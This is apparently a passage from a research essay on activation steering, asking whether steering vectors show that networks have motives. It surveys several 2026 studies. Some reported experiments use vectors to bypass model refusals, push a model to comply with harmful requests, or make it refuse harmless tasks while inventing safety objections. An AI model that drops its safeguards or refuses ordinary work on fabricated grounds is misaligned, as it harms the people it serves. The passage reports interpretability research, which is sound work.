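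Irrelevant vectors don't change every kind of answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models notice when researchers add a concept to their activations. A model might answer "yes" only because the added vector makes it agree with everything. To check, the researchers added the same vectors while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no. The model didn't say yes more often, although very strong steering made its answers incoherent. Researchers can't assume that unrelated concepts will or won't have an effect, so each experiment needs its own control.

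### Vectors for competing targets

Even a vector that outperforms both of these controls may act on something broader than its name suggests. For example, a vector made from honest and dishonest answers could encode moral language in general. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) devised a test that compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. Their targets were Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

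The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector came from contrasting an instruction to apply a Kantian or utilitarian framework with a neutral request for a decision and reasons. Another language model scored every answer for both frameworks, from 0 to 1. Asking for a framework in the prompt raised its score relative to the other's by 0.75 to 1, but the vectors moved both scores together. Even at the higher of two strengths, the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and in 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model, the two vectors produced exactly the same answer.

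The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. Suppose that the first of two activations encodes whether to apply an ethical framework and the second encodes which one. With v_K = (4, 1) and v_U = (4, −1), the shared part is (4, 0) and the difference is (0, 1). The difference then accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the real models it was 5% to 8%. Both vectors mostly amounted to a request to apply some ethical framework.

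Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the test once they were strong enough, so the method doesn't always blur competing targets. A vector containing only the difference between the frameworks could recover a quarter to two fifths of the effect of prompting. The models represent the difference, but the usual method mostly captures something else. The main experiment tested on only eight situations, though the central result held on 24 more.

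Comparing against random vectors couldn't have revealed this, because a vector for ethics in general would easily beat them. Xu and Sun argue that any claim that a model holds some value needs the same check. The "niceness vector" in Turner's conjecture would need it too. A natural comparison would be a vector for formal politeness, built from pairs of prompts that differ in formal politeness but are equally kind.

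### The order of "men and women"

Word order can show a statistical preference without any obvious motive behind it. English speakers usually write "men and women" rather than "women and men", although both are grammatical. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, collected 75 such pairs in each of eight languages. They measured how often each order occurs in large collections of web text and compared these frequencies with the probabilities that language models give to each order.

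Yang and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of Qwen3-4B's activations, to predict how strong the usual preference is, whichever order it favours. The best version, at layer 14, ranked the pairs moderately well, with a correlation of 0.576. A version that used only about 12 of the layer's 2,560 dimensions reached 0.522, and they used its direction as a steering vector.

Adding the vector made the model's likely orders less likely and its unlikely orders more likely, rather than pushing every pair towards the same order. This is closer to multiplying the log-odds by a number below 1 than to adding a constant to them. If steering halves the log-odds, an order with a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.75 and one with a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.25. In Turkish, the model started out preferring the equivalent of "women and men", so steering made "men and women" more likely.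 In Japanese and Chinese, the preference for "men and women" was so strong that steering hardly changed it.

A shard theorist might hope to see something like this from a motive. The direction seems to track how strongly the model favours one option, its effect depends on the context, and changing it changes the choice. Yet the preference presumably comes from how often phrases appear in the model's training text, and nobody would suggest that the model wants men to come first. A direction that encodes the strength of a preference therefore isn't enough to show a motive.

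The experiment is less clear as evidence that steering controls the strength of preferences. The flattening was clearest at large positive steering strengths, but in the "men and women" example the preferences also weakened at negative ones. If the direction simply encoded the strength of a preference, negative steering should have strengthened them. General disruption could also make a confident choice more even, so a comparison with random vectors of the same size would be valuable.

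### A route that training never rewarded

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, come closest to testing whether steering needs a learned motive. They trained a small policy network to walk from a start square to a goal in a grid with an upper and a lower route. Reward depended only on reaching the goal. They then tried to steer the agent to prefer one route.

They compared their own method with several others. Contrastive activation addition averages the activations over runs along each route and subtracts one average from the other, much as Turner's recipe does with prompts. K-Steer steers using a classifier trained to tell the routes apart, and COAST strengthens activation patterns typical of the wanted route but not of the other. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the intended route when steered toward the upper route and when steered toward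 the lower one.

| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The older methods failed because of what the agent sees at the fork. It has no memory, so its activations there depend only on its current observation. They are the same list of numbers, h, whether it is about to go up or down, and the difference is

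h − h = 0

Because the runs differ only after the agent has chosen a route, a vector taken from the later squares represents where the agent is, rather than whatever would make it choose that route.

Policy Gradient Steering works out how the activations would have to change to make a given move more likely:

1. Let the agent walk to the goal several times and give each run a score, high for the wanted route and low for the other.
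2. At each step, compute the direction in activation space that would most increase the log-probability of the move the agent made.
3. Weight each of these directions by how much better or worse than a baseline the run went from that step on.
4. Average them into one vector, scale it and add it at every step from then on.

For runs that the agent itself produced, the vector is

v = average of (G − b) × ∇_h log π(a | o)

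where G is the score from that step on, b is the baseline and π(a | o) is the probability of move a given observation o. The symbol ∇_h stands for the direction of steepest increase as the activations change. At the fork, the directions for "up" and "down" differ even though the activations don't. One example run along each route was enough to raise the probability of the upper route to 0.82. The steered agent still reached the goal efficiently, in about 4.5 steps on average compared with 4.4.

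According to shard theory, a shard for the upper route would form only if taking that route had been more closely associated with reward than taking the other. Training rewarded this agent equally for reaching the goal by either route, yet steering produced a strong preference for either one. So creating a preference by steering doesn't show that the network already had a value that steering strengthened.

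The failure of the older methods does not confirm Schulz's suggestion that it might be harder to steer an agent towards a goal for which it has no shard. Those methods would face the same problem at the fork in an agent that had learned to value the upper route, because its activations there would also be identical on every run.

The control is also limited, because Policy Gradient Steering searches directly for whatever changes the behaviour, so it is unsurprising that it finds something. Turner's vectors came from comparing two inputs, without such a search, so their success is slightly more informative about how the network is organised. The gridworld vector may also only make certain moves more likely on certain squares, like the fixed penalty on a path in the earlier fork example. Poupart and colleagues caution that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a vector means or how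 it works.

Steering vectors can combine well in a network that learned by imitation, even when they represent what look more like skills than separate desires. Poupart and colleagues steered Maia, a chess network trained to predict human players' moves, with vectors for three tactics: the fork, the pin and the skewer. Each vector alone raised the log-probability of the right move in puzzles of its kind by 0.40 on average. With all three active, the average gain was 0.80. So the finding by Turner's team that the cheese vector and the top-right vector could work together in the maze doesn't necessarily mean that the network had two separate motives.

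A simulated football team completed only 6 passes per match without steering and about 30 with the steering vector, though the number varied a lot between matches. With a random vector, scaled to change the players' action probabilities by about the same amount, the team completed 5.6. This is a better control than a random vector matched only for size, because it shows that an equally large change in behaviour doesn't by itself produce more passing. It still doesn't show whether the steered players want to pass.

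### What a shard theorist can reply

A shard theorist can accept these results and reply that they aren't evidence that motives are any harder to steer. Someone who can fool a thermostat's sensor with a heater may also be able to change its target temperature. If a network represents its motives the same way it represents weddings, a method that works on nearly any direction should work on motives too. The control cases even support the broad version of Turner's conjecture, that simple edits to activations can change a wide range of a model's properties.

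This reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the argument from steering successes alone. If steering works on motives because it works on almost everything, its success can't show that a motive was there. A vector's name can't show this either, since a Kantian vector can turn out to be a vector for ethics in general. The gridworld agent shows that even a new, stable preference that leaves the agent's abilities intact doesn't require a pre-existing motive.

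Shard theorists therefore have to find something that vectors for motives do and control vectors don't. One way is to give both the same tests. Suppose a language model is working as an agent and can choose between a short task and a longer one that ends in planning a wedding. A vector that only activates the concept of weddings should make the agent write about flowers and cake, but not make it choose the longer task. A vector that strengthens a motive to help the user should make the agent take on extra work to help, even when helping requires unfamiliar actions and the word "help" never appears. If the wedding vector also made the agent choose the longer task, either the test would be too weak to identify motives or steering would have given the model an unexpected motive.

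## What the response to steering strength can show

When experimenters raise the steering strength, behaviour often changes by degrees. This looks like evidence for motives, because motives also come in degrees. A hungry rat will put up with more for food than one that has just eaten. If a vector acts on a motive, raising the steering strength should intensify that motive. Turner's second condition for steering a motive is similar: adding more of a direction should engage the right circuitry more strongly. The location of the cheese does not seem to come in degrees, since the cheese is either on a square or not.

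But beliefs come in degrees too. In the earlier example of the fork, an edit lowered the agent's probability of cheese from 0.9 to 0.25, and a smaller edit could have lowered it less. A network also outputs probabilities, so anything that affects its output can affect it slightly. The dose-response curve, which relates steering strength to the size of the behavioural change, is therefore evidence of a motive only if it has some feature that other influences on the output would not produce.

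### Why the curve is S-shaped

Suppose that steering with strength m adds a·m to the log-odds of a choice, as in the Bayesian account. If p is the probability of the choice and b is its log-odds without steering, then

log [p / (1 − p)] = a·m + b

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·m + b)))

This is an S-shaped curve. For example, a vector might move the probability of a choice from 0.01 to 0.99. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, whose natural logarithm is about −4.6, and 0.99 gives +4.6. The log-odds therefore rise by 9.2, which multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801. If the strength went from −1 to 1, then a = 4.6 and b = 0.

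| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Each step adds 2.3 to the log-odds, but the first raises the probability by 8 percentage points and the second by 41. These uneven increases come entirely from converting log-odds into probabilities, and they would occur whatever the vector encoded. Someone looking only at the probabilities might mistake them for evidence that the vector had activated a motive at some threshold and later satisfied it.

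A straight line in log-odds isn't a sign of a motive either. Let L(h) be the log-odds as a function of the activations h. If L is smooth, then for small m

L(h + m·v) ≈ L(h) + m × (∇L · v)

where ∇L · v is the rate at which the log-odds change in the direction of v. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so this holds for a random v as well, though usually with a shallow slope. The steepness of the line and how far it continues depend on the vector. That there is a line at all does not.

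A smooth, steep response to steering strength is not enough to show a motive, because a direction that merely favours one digit over another can produce the same kind of response. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which choosing a digit earned that many points but could also bring a described pain or pleasure. To check that their steering method worked, they steered along a direction built to favour the answer "2" over "3". The log-odds of "2" over "3" rose by about 0.41 per unit of strength. This response was much stronger and more regular than the one they got from a pain–pleasure direction, which did almost nothing at low strengths.

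### Two models of the whole curve

Bigelow and colleagues tested the straight-line assumption on every combination of 33 steering strengths between −10 and 10 and 25 different numbers of examples in the prompt, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They fitted the four constants of their formula to the results at some of the strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at the others. Across five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98 for both Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

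These fits cover only moderate strengths, from about −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back towards 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona. This does not necessarily show indifference, because "Yes" was the persona's answer to only half of the questions, and a model that said "Yes" to everything or answered at random would also score 0.5.

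The formula also fits things other than personas. The correlation was 0.96 on the task with swapped sentiment labels and 0.87 for a group of traits that appear more readily in models' self-descriptions, including interests in science and music. So the formula fit an arbitrary relabelling task better than it fit traits that look somewhat like motives.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extended the model to high strengths. They start from the idea that ordinary inputs put a layer's activations in a limited region of activation space, and that later layers learned to process activations from this region. A steering vector pushes the activations along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. The log-odds then follow

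(α·m + β) × D(m) + b

where α sets how strongly the vector pushes towards the target, β and b are constants, and D(m) is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the later layers can still use the activations. For positive strengths,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

where m₊ is the strength at which the steered activations lie closest to the familiar region, and L₊ and p₊ set how quickly D declines on either side of it. Negative strengths have three constants of their own.

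With α = 4, L₊ = 4, p₊ = 2 and the other constants at zero, the log-odds are 1.8 at a strength of 0.5, 2.6 at 1, 2.0 at 2 and 0.6 at 4. The probability rises from 0.50 at zero strength to 0.93 at 1, then falls to 0.65 at 4. The pull towards the target, α·m, keeps growing, but the rest of the network becomes less able to use it.

These are the log-odds of a text that expresses a concept over a matched text that doesn't. Xu and colleagues call them "preference", which is a little misleading here because the concept can be anything. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the measured log-odds that the fitted curve accounts for, for vectors made by subtracting average activations.

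| What the vector targets | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ten concepts from AXBENCH | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The same family of curves fits both power-seeking, which is about as motive-like as a target can be, and the mostly arbitrary concepts in the AXBENCH benchmark. Fine-tuning the weights by varying amounts also produced curves of this shape. The formula has nine adjustable constants, so it would probably fit many smooth curves that rise and then level off. A close fit also doesn't mean that the vector had a large effect. In the tests of final performance, the same type of vector raised the share of psychopathic answers from 50% to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen.

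Other work finds the same decline at high strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a trait first rose with steering strength and then fell, while the coherence of the answers dropped throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends staying below the point where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens or stops responding to the prompt. Very strong steering could cut a model off from its prompt because layers rescale the residual stream before reading it. Once m·v is much longer than h, the rescaled sum is almost the same for every h. A motive can't affect behavior much when the network no longer responds to its situation, so a decline at high strength is weak evidence about whether a motive was there at low strength.

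### What one unit of strength does

Steering strength has no scale on which one unit means roughly the same thing each time, as a dial for a motive should. This is partly because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activations.

Let r be the length of the activations at one token and c the cosine of their angle to the steering direction, so that c = 1 means they point straight along it and c = 0 means they are perpendicular to it. If v has length one, adding m·v gives

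new length = √(r² + 2mrc + m²)

new cosine = (rc + m) / new length

Suppose two tokens have activation vectors perpendicular to v, with lengths 10 and 40, and an experimenter adds v with a strength of 10. The first token's vector grows by 41% and turns 45 degrees towards v, while the second's grows by 3% and turns 14 degrees. Raising the strength also has a diminishing effect on a vector's direction. For the first token, strengths of 10, 20 and 40 give cosines with v of 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97, and no strength can take the cosine above 1. If the effect of steering levels off as strength increases, the cause may therefore be geometry alone rather than a motive reaching its maximum.

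In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the change in an activation's direction or the change in its length matters. They trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven language models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length performed close to chance. They then held the cosine fixed at 0.7 during steering and made the activations 20% longer. The effect on the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points, but perplexity on ordinary text fell by a factor of about 1.8.

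So direction mostly determines what the model expresses, and length affects how well it keeps functioning. A single steering strength changes both, by different amounts at different tokens. If behaviour changes at high strength, the curve alone can't reveal whether the cause was the turn towards the concept or the damage that came with it. Plotting behaviour against the cosine would at least separate these. (It still wouldn't show whether the concept was a motive.)

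Expressing the strength as a share of the activations' length doesn't solve the problem across layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its vectors by the typical length of the activations at each layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore added vectors about 2.5 times as long at layer 24. The paper attributes the incoherent output at that layer to this increase, even though the vectors were no longer relative to the activations.

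The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the setting. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) used vectors meant to induce or bypass refusals and measured each model's full response curve both in ordinary chat and as a tool-using agent. When Gemma-3-12B worked as an agent, steering reached half of its full effect at 62% of the strength needed in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more strength as an agent than in chat, although this difference was less certain in a stricter analysis.

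If Pinto had tested only one steering strength, his result would have depended heavily on which one he chose. At one strength, the effect on Llama as an agent was 7% of the effect in chat, and at another it was 111%. In each of the five cases in this analysis, steering looked stronger in agents than in chat at some strengths and weaker at others. Someone who treated the size of the effect as a measure of motivation could conclude from the same vector that working as an agent weakens a model's motive or strengthens it, depending on the strength tested.

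Fitting a curve to the responses can also mislead. With one vector in OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after its output had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the halfway point at 37, in the middle of this fall, so the agent appeared to need more than twice as much steering as the chat model. The measured responses crossed one half at a slightly lower strength in the agent than in the chat model. Pinto excluded this case, although it would have been his largest increase.

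### Averages that hide reversals

Most published curves are averages over many inputs. The average can behave well while the vector backfires on some of them.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors had the intended effect on average for many of these behaviours, but the effect varied greatly between questions, and on some it was negligible or the opposite of what was intended. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

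Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between contrasting training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the training activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. He concludes that steering is unreliable where a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

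Variation in a steering vector's effect across contexts would support shard theory only if it followed something the theory predicts, such as which situations had earned the model rewards in training. A shard should matter more in some contexts than in others, but a vector for weddings would also have unreliable effects if the model represented weddings in several different ways.

Reversals also distort the average curve. Suppose that every question starts at a probability of 0.50, and that each unit of a vector's strength adds 3 to the log-odds on half of the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half.

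| Steering strength | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The average rises and then falls, much like the curve of a model that is becoming incoherent, although neither group of questions shows this pattern on its own. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than raw behaviour, so it could describe a group of questions very accurately without describing what happens on any one of them. Treating steering strength as the intensity of a motive therefore requires the curves for individual inputs.

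### Which curves would be informative

Reversing the sign of the vector is an easy test. If adding the vector strengthens a motive, subtracting it should weaken that motive, at least until the behaviour reaches a limit. General damage tends to push behaviour the same way whatever the sign, as may have happened with Yang and colleagues' word-order vector. Opposite effects would therefore make damage an unlikely explanation, but a vector that raises or lowers a belief instead of a motive would also produce them.

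It also matters whether the effect appears at strengths that occur in normal use. An experimenter can measure how far the activations move along v when the situation changes naturally, for example when a user goes from mentioning a problem to begging for help. If they move by 2 units, and adding 2 units of v produces the same change in behaviour, adding the vector probably reproduces something the network does anyway. If it takes 40 units, the network may be responding in a way it never otherwise would. The strongest edits to the maze agent's channel 55 fail this test, and the uniform offset in Heist may too.

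Comparing a steering vector with control vectors of the same length is more useful at every strength than at just one. Pinto ran at least five random vectors at each strength, and accepted a fitted curve only if its halfway points lay below the strength at which the real vector's effect stopped standing out from theirs. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also used a matched random vector, which had no effect on choices that a preference vector controlled. As with single successes, a vector for an unrelated but meaningful concept would be a stricter comparison.

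### An exchange rate with real incentives

The most informative curve would show the effect of steering in units of something the agent already responds to, such as points or distance. If an agent normally gives up a piece of cheese for 2 points, but after steering gives it up only for 4, the steering was worth 2 points. If a motive has adjustable intensity, it should be measurable in this way, and the measured value should stay about the same when the layout, the wording or the required action changes.

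One price isn't enough. Suppose that the log-odds of taking q pieces of cheese instead of x points are

w·q − k·x

where w is the value of each piece and k is the agent's sensitivity to points. The agent is indifferent when x = w·q / k. With w = 1 and k = 0.5, it wants 2 points for one piece and 6 points for three. Several kinds of steering would raise the price of one piece to 4.

| Effect of steering | Price of one piece | Price of three pieces | Chance of choosing 4 points over 2 |
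|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Doubles the value of cheese | 4 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Adds a fixed push of 1 towards the cheese option | 4 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Halves sensitivity to points | 4 | 12 | 0.62 |

The experimenter can identify the fixed push, the kind of effect one would expect from steering towards the answer "2", from how many points the agent will give up for three pieces of cheese. This measurement doesn't distinguish an agent that wants cheese more from one that has stopped paying attention to points, so the experimenter also needs choices that involve only points. The earlier tests for beliefs are still necessary, because a belief that the cheese is more likely to be real would also proportionally raise the number of points the agent will give up.

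Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, come closest to measuring such a rate. They steered Qwen3-4B with a fear vector while it decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning G dollars or losing L. They then fitted

log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β_G·G + β_L·L

The ratio −β_L / β_G is how many extra dollars of possible gain make up for each extra dollar of possible loss. As the steering strength increased, the ratio rose from about 1 to about 1.5. If we ignore the constant β₀, this means the possible gain required for the model to accept a possible loss of $10 rose from about $10 to about $15.

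In a separate set of choices between gambles and sure payments, the value of x dollars was modelled as x^ρ. Fear steering gradually lowered ρ from about 0.95 to 0.8. If the model weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities, this reduces what a 50% chance of $100 is worth to it from about $48 to $42. Telling the model in its prompt to be afraid had a much cruder effect. Medium fear could make it reject nearly every gamble, so no exchange rate between gambles and sure payments could be measured.

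The smooth change in these ratios is better evidence than an S-curve, because it shows that steering changes how the model trades one quantity against another. But the ratios don't isolate the effect of a single motive. The fear vector also made the model treat small and moderate probabilities as lower than they were, which is closer to a change in belief. It lowered β₀, so the model accepted a loss of any size only with an added premium. At high strengths, expected payoffs had less effect on the model's choices, as the last row of the table shows. A model that had only learned how frightened people gamble could also show this pattern when writing as one of them.

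Bianco and Shiller's game could yield a more direct measure. In their prompts, the answers "2" and "3" always differed by one point. Varying that difference along with the steering strength would show how many points a given amount of steering is worth. Swapping which digit stands for which outcome would show whether steering shifts the model toward an outcome or toward a digit.

Points may be an unreliable measure, however. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number shouldn't affect a player who only maximises expected payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, and that some models moved in opposite directions. An exchange rate measured with prizes of 2 and 4 points might not hold for prizes of 200 and 400, even if the steering did the same thing. Experimenters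 would have to measure how the unsteered model responds to points at each scale before using points to measure anything else.

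## Directions that track and change a language model's preferences

Besides using points, researchers can measure what a model favours by offering it thousands of choices between tasks and estimating from these how much it favours each task. Oscar Gilg and three colleagues did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, then looked inside the network for a direction that tracks the estimates. They found one that predicts which tasks a model will choose and, in one of their two models, controls the choice almost completely.

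### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to do. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. They did the same with Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model. From the choices they estimated a utility for each task, on the assumption that a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. In the standard version of this model,

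P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If both spreads are 1, the model chooses a task whose utility is 1 higher about 76% of the time, and one whose utility is 2 higher about 92% of the time. Gemma's least favourite tasks included bribing employees to leak information and selling herbal supplements with false claims about ageing. A comic story about the characters in a television series was near the top.

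Utilities like these only summarise behaviour. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes a scale of value that reflects an agent's choices from one that produces them, and fitting numbers to choices can only establish the first. To look for the second, the researchers trained a linear probe,

μ̂ = v·x + b

where x is the list of activations at the token that ends the user's message, and training picks v and b to bring μ̂ as close as possible to the fitted utility. The direction v is the "preference vector". On tasks the probe had never seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87.

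### Liking a task or describing it

A network might represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. High correlations don't show whether the preference vector encodes a description or an evaluation. Gemma usually avoids harmful tasks, so a direction that encoded only harmfulness would predict many of its choices.

For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers and plays no part in Gemma's choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes fitted to either model's activations, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training.

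A better test keeps the task the same and changes the character the model is playing. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic. They gave Gemma conversations in which the assistant had already done what the user asked, and read the probe at the end of the answer. In one of the two conditions, the prompt also told Gemma that it was a man who takes pleasure in suffering. The table shows the average probe score for the harmful tasks minus the average for the harmless ones.

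| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

We would expect this change of sign if the vector represents how much the current character likes a task. The encoder received the same conversations, including the description of the evil character, but its difference shrank without changing sign. A prompt describing a different character, an AI with a rich inner life, also shrank the preference vector's difference without reversing it, so not every character produces the reversal.

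However, the reversal occurred in only one of four cases. When the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's message or used Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference but did not reverse it. The encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline either. The researchers trained its probe on the same utilities, and that probe's scores for true and false statements reverse when the prompt tells the model to lie. The contrast between the two probes is therefore more a matter of degree than the table suggests.

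Smaller changes of preference gave steadier results in both models. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The probe also followed the choices when a task combined something the prompt told the model to like with something it told the model to dislike, for example a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious. In another experiment, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the task matching the changed sentence had the largest shift in score out of 50 tasks.

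These results make it hard to maintain that the vector only describes the task, but they are less of a problem for the view that it describes the character the model is playing. On Andreas's account, a language model represents what the author of a text wants and writes accordingly, so it would need to represent how well each task suits that character. The vector might represent this, and perhaps something broader. It separates true statements from false ones, although nobody trained it to, and in Gemma the separation reverses when the prompt describes a compulsive liar. This would be strange if the vector represented which tasks are enjoyable, but not if it represented what the current speaker would be inclined to say or do.

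### Changing the choice

To steer Gemma, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at a strength of −0.06 and about 99% of the time at +0.06. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not. The researchers chose this range of strengths after looking at the results, which makes the effect look slightly stronger, but a swing of 98 percentage points doesn't depend much on the exact range.

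The researchers tested every pair of tasks in both orders and the effect followed the task, so the vector isn't simply pushing the model to answer "A" or "B". It also acts before the model has settled on an answer. Steering worked best at layers 17 to 26. In a separate experiment, the researchers presented the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from that run into the original one. This often reversed the choice, but only at later layers, from about 25 to 34.

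They then varied what the two runs had in common. With copying at every layer, the choice reversed 84% of the time when both runs contained the same tasks, 75% when the tasks had different labels, and only 31% when the second run contained two unrelated tasks. So by the end of the message, the activations seem to record mainly which task the model has chosen and, to a lesser extent, its position. The steering vector probably changes something about each task that this choice depends on.

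The results of steering only one task are more informative than the full swing. In pairs of harmless tasks, subtracting the vector from one task could stop Gemma from ever choosing it, but adding the vector helped only a little. The S-shape of the probability curve can't explain this asymmetry, because the curve is steepest around 50%, where these choices start. The limit must lie in whatever the vector changes. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can.

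Adding the vector to a task made the evil persona choose it, even when the task was a harmless one that the persona despises according to its prompt. If the vector encoded harmlessness, it should have put the evil persona off. A sceptic could otherwise have used that reading to argue that ordinary tasks can't become much more harmless than they are. Adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks also had a larger effect under the evil persona, raising the probability of choosing that task above 70%. This makes sense if the vector represents liking and the evil persona has more room to like harmless tasks better. It is the best evidence in the study that the direction is evaluative, because the same edit to the same kind of task has effects that depend on what the character wants.

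Steering also affected whether the assistant would do a task at all. Adding the vector throughout raised the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the assistant refuse harmless requests, but at high positive strengths the assistant also sometimes turned down work as beneath it, so the vector doesn't simply encode obedience. Since steering changes whether the model does a task as well as which of two tasks it chooses, there is some evidence that it changes a preference rather than a habit of answering.

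But steering may also change what the model believes about a task. When Gemma refused harmless requests, it invented safety problems to justify the refusal. The researchers tested this kind of effect with long business prompts. One prompt asks a finance chief to draft an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Adding the vector over the words that describe the tip-off made Gemma less likely to object. In an innocent version of the prompt, Gemma never reported an ethical problem without steering, but it did so 49% of the time when the researchers subtracted the vector over the corresponding words. When they subtracted it over unrelated words instead, Gemma reported a problem 2% of the time.

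The invented objections could reflect a change in what the model favours, since people who dislike a task also find reasons not to do it. They could equally reflect the model mistaking a harmless task for a harmful one. Factual questions could help separate these explanations. If the steered model correctly reports who the email is for and what it discloses, but still objects to writing it, a changed belief is less likely. It would also help to ask the model which of two tasks it would rather avoid. A vector that only makes a task stand out should make the model name that task both when asked which it prefers and when asked which it would rather avoid.

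### One vector, several characters

The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on the default assistant works for other characters. They wrote prompts for six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil persona, and measured each one's utilities separately. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions could correlate with another character's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but a correlation of +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The probe was also a better predictor than the assistant's utilities for every other character.

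The assistant's probe had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, so it accounted for about 6% of their variation. Steering transferred better, moving the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across the six characters.

When the researchers steered the evil persona, the effect depended on which task they steered. This is evidence against the explanation that the vector makes the model comply with whatever character the prompt describes, because steering would then always push the evil persona towards the harmful task. Similar transfer appeared in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that got their characters from fine-tuning rather than from a prompt. On open-ended questions, adding the vector made the evil persona more evil, while the default assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore does not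 represent a fixed preference, such as liking cruelty or liking honesty. These results do not settle whether characters that share the direction can still have separate values.

### Where the vector stops working

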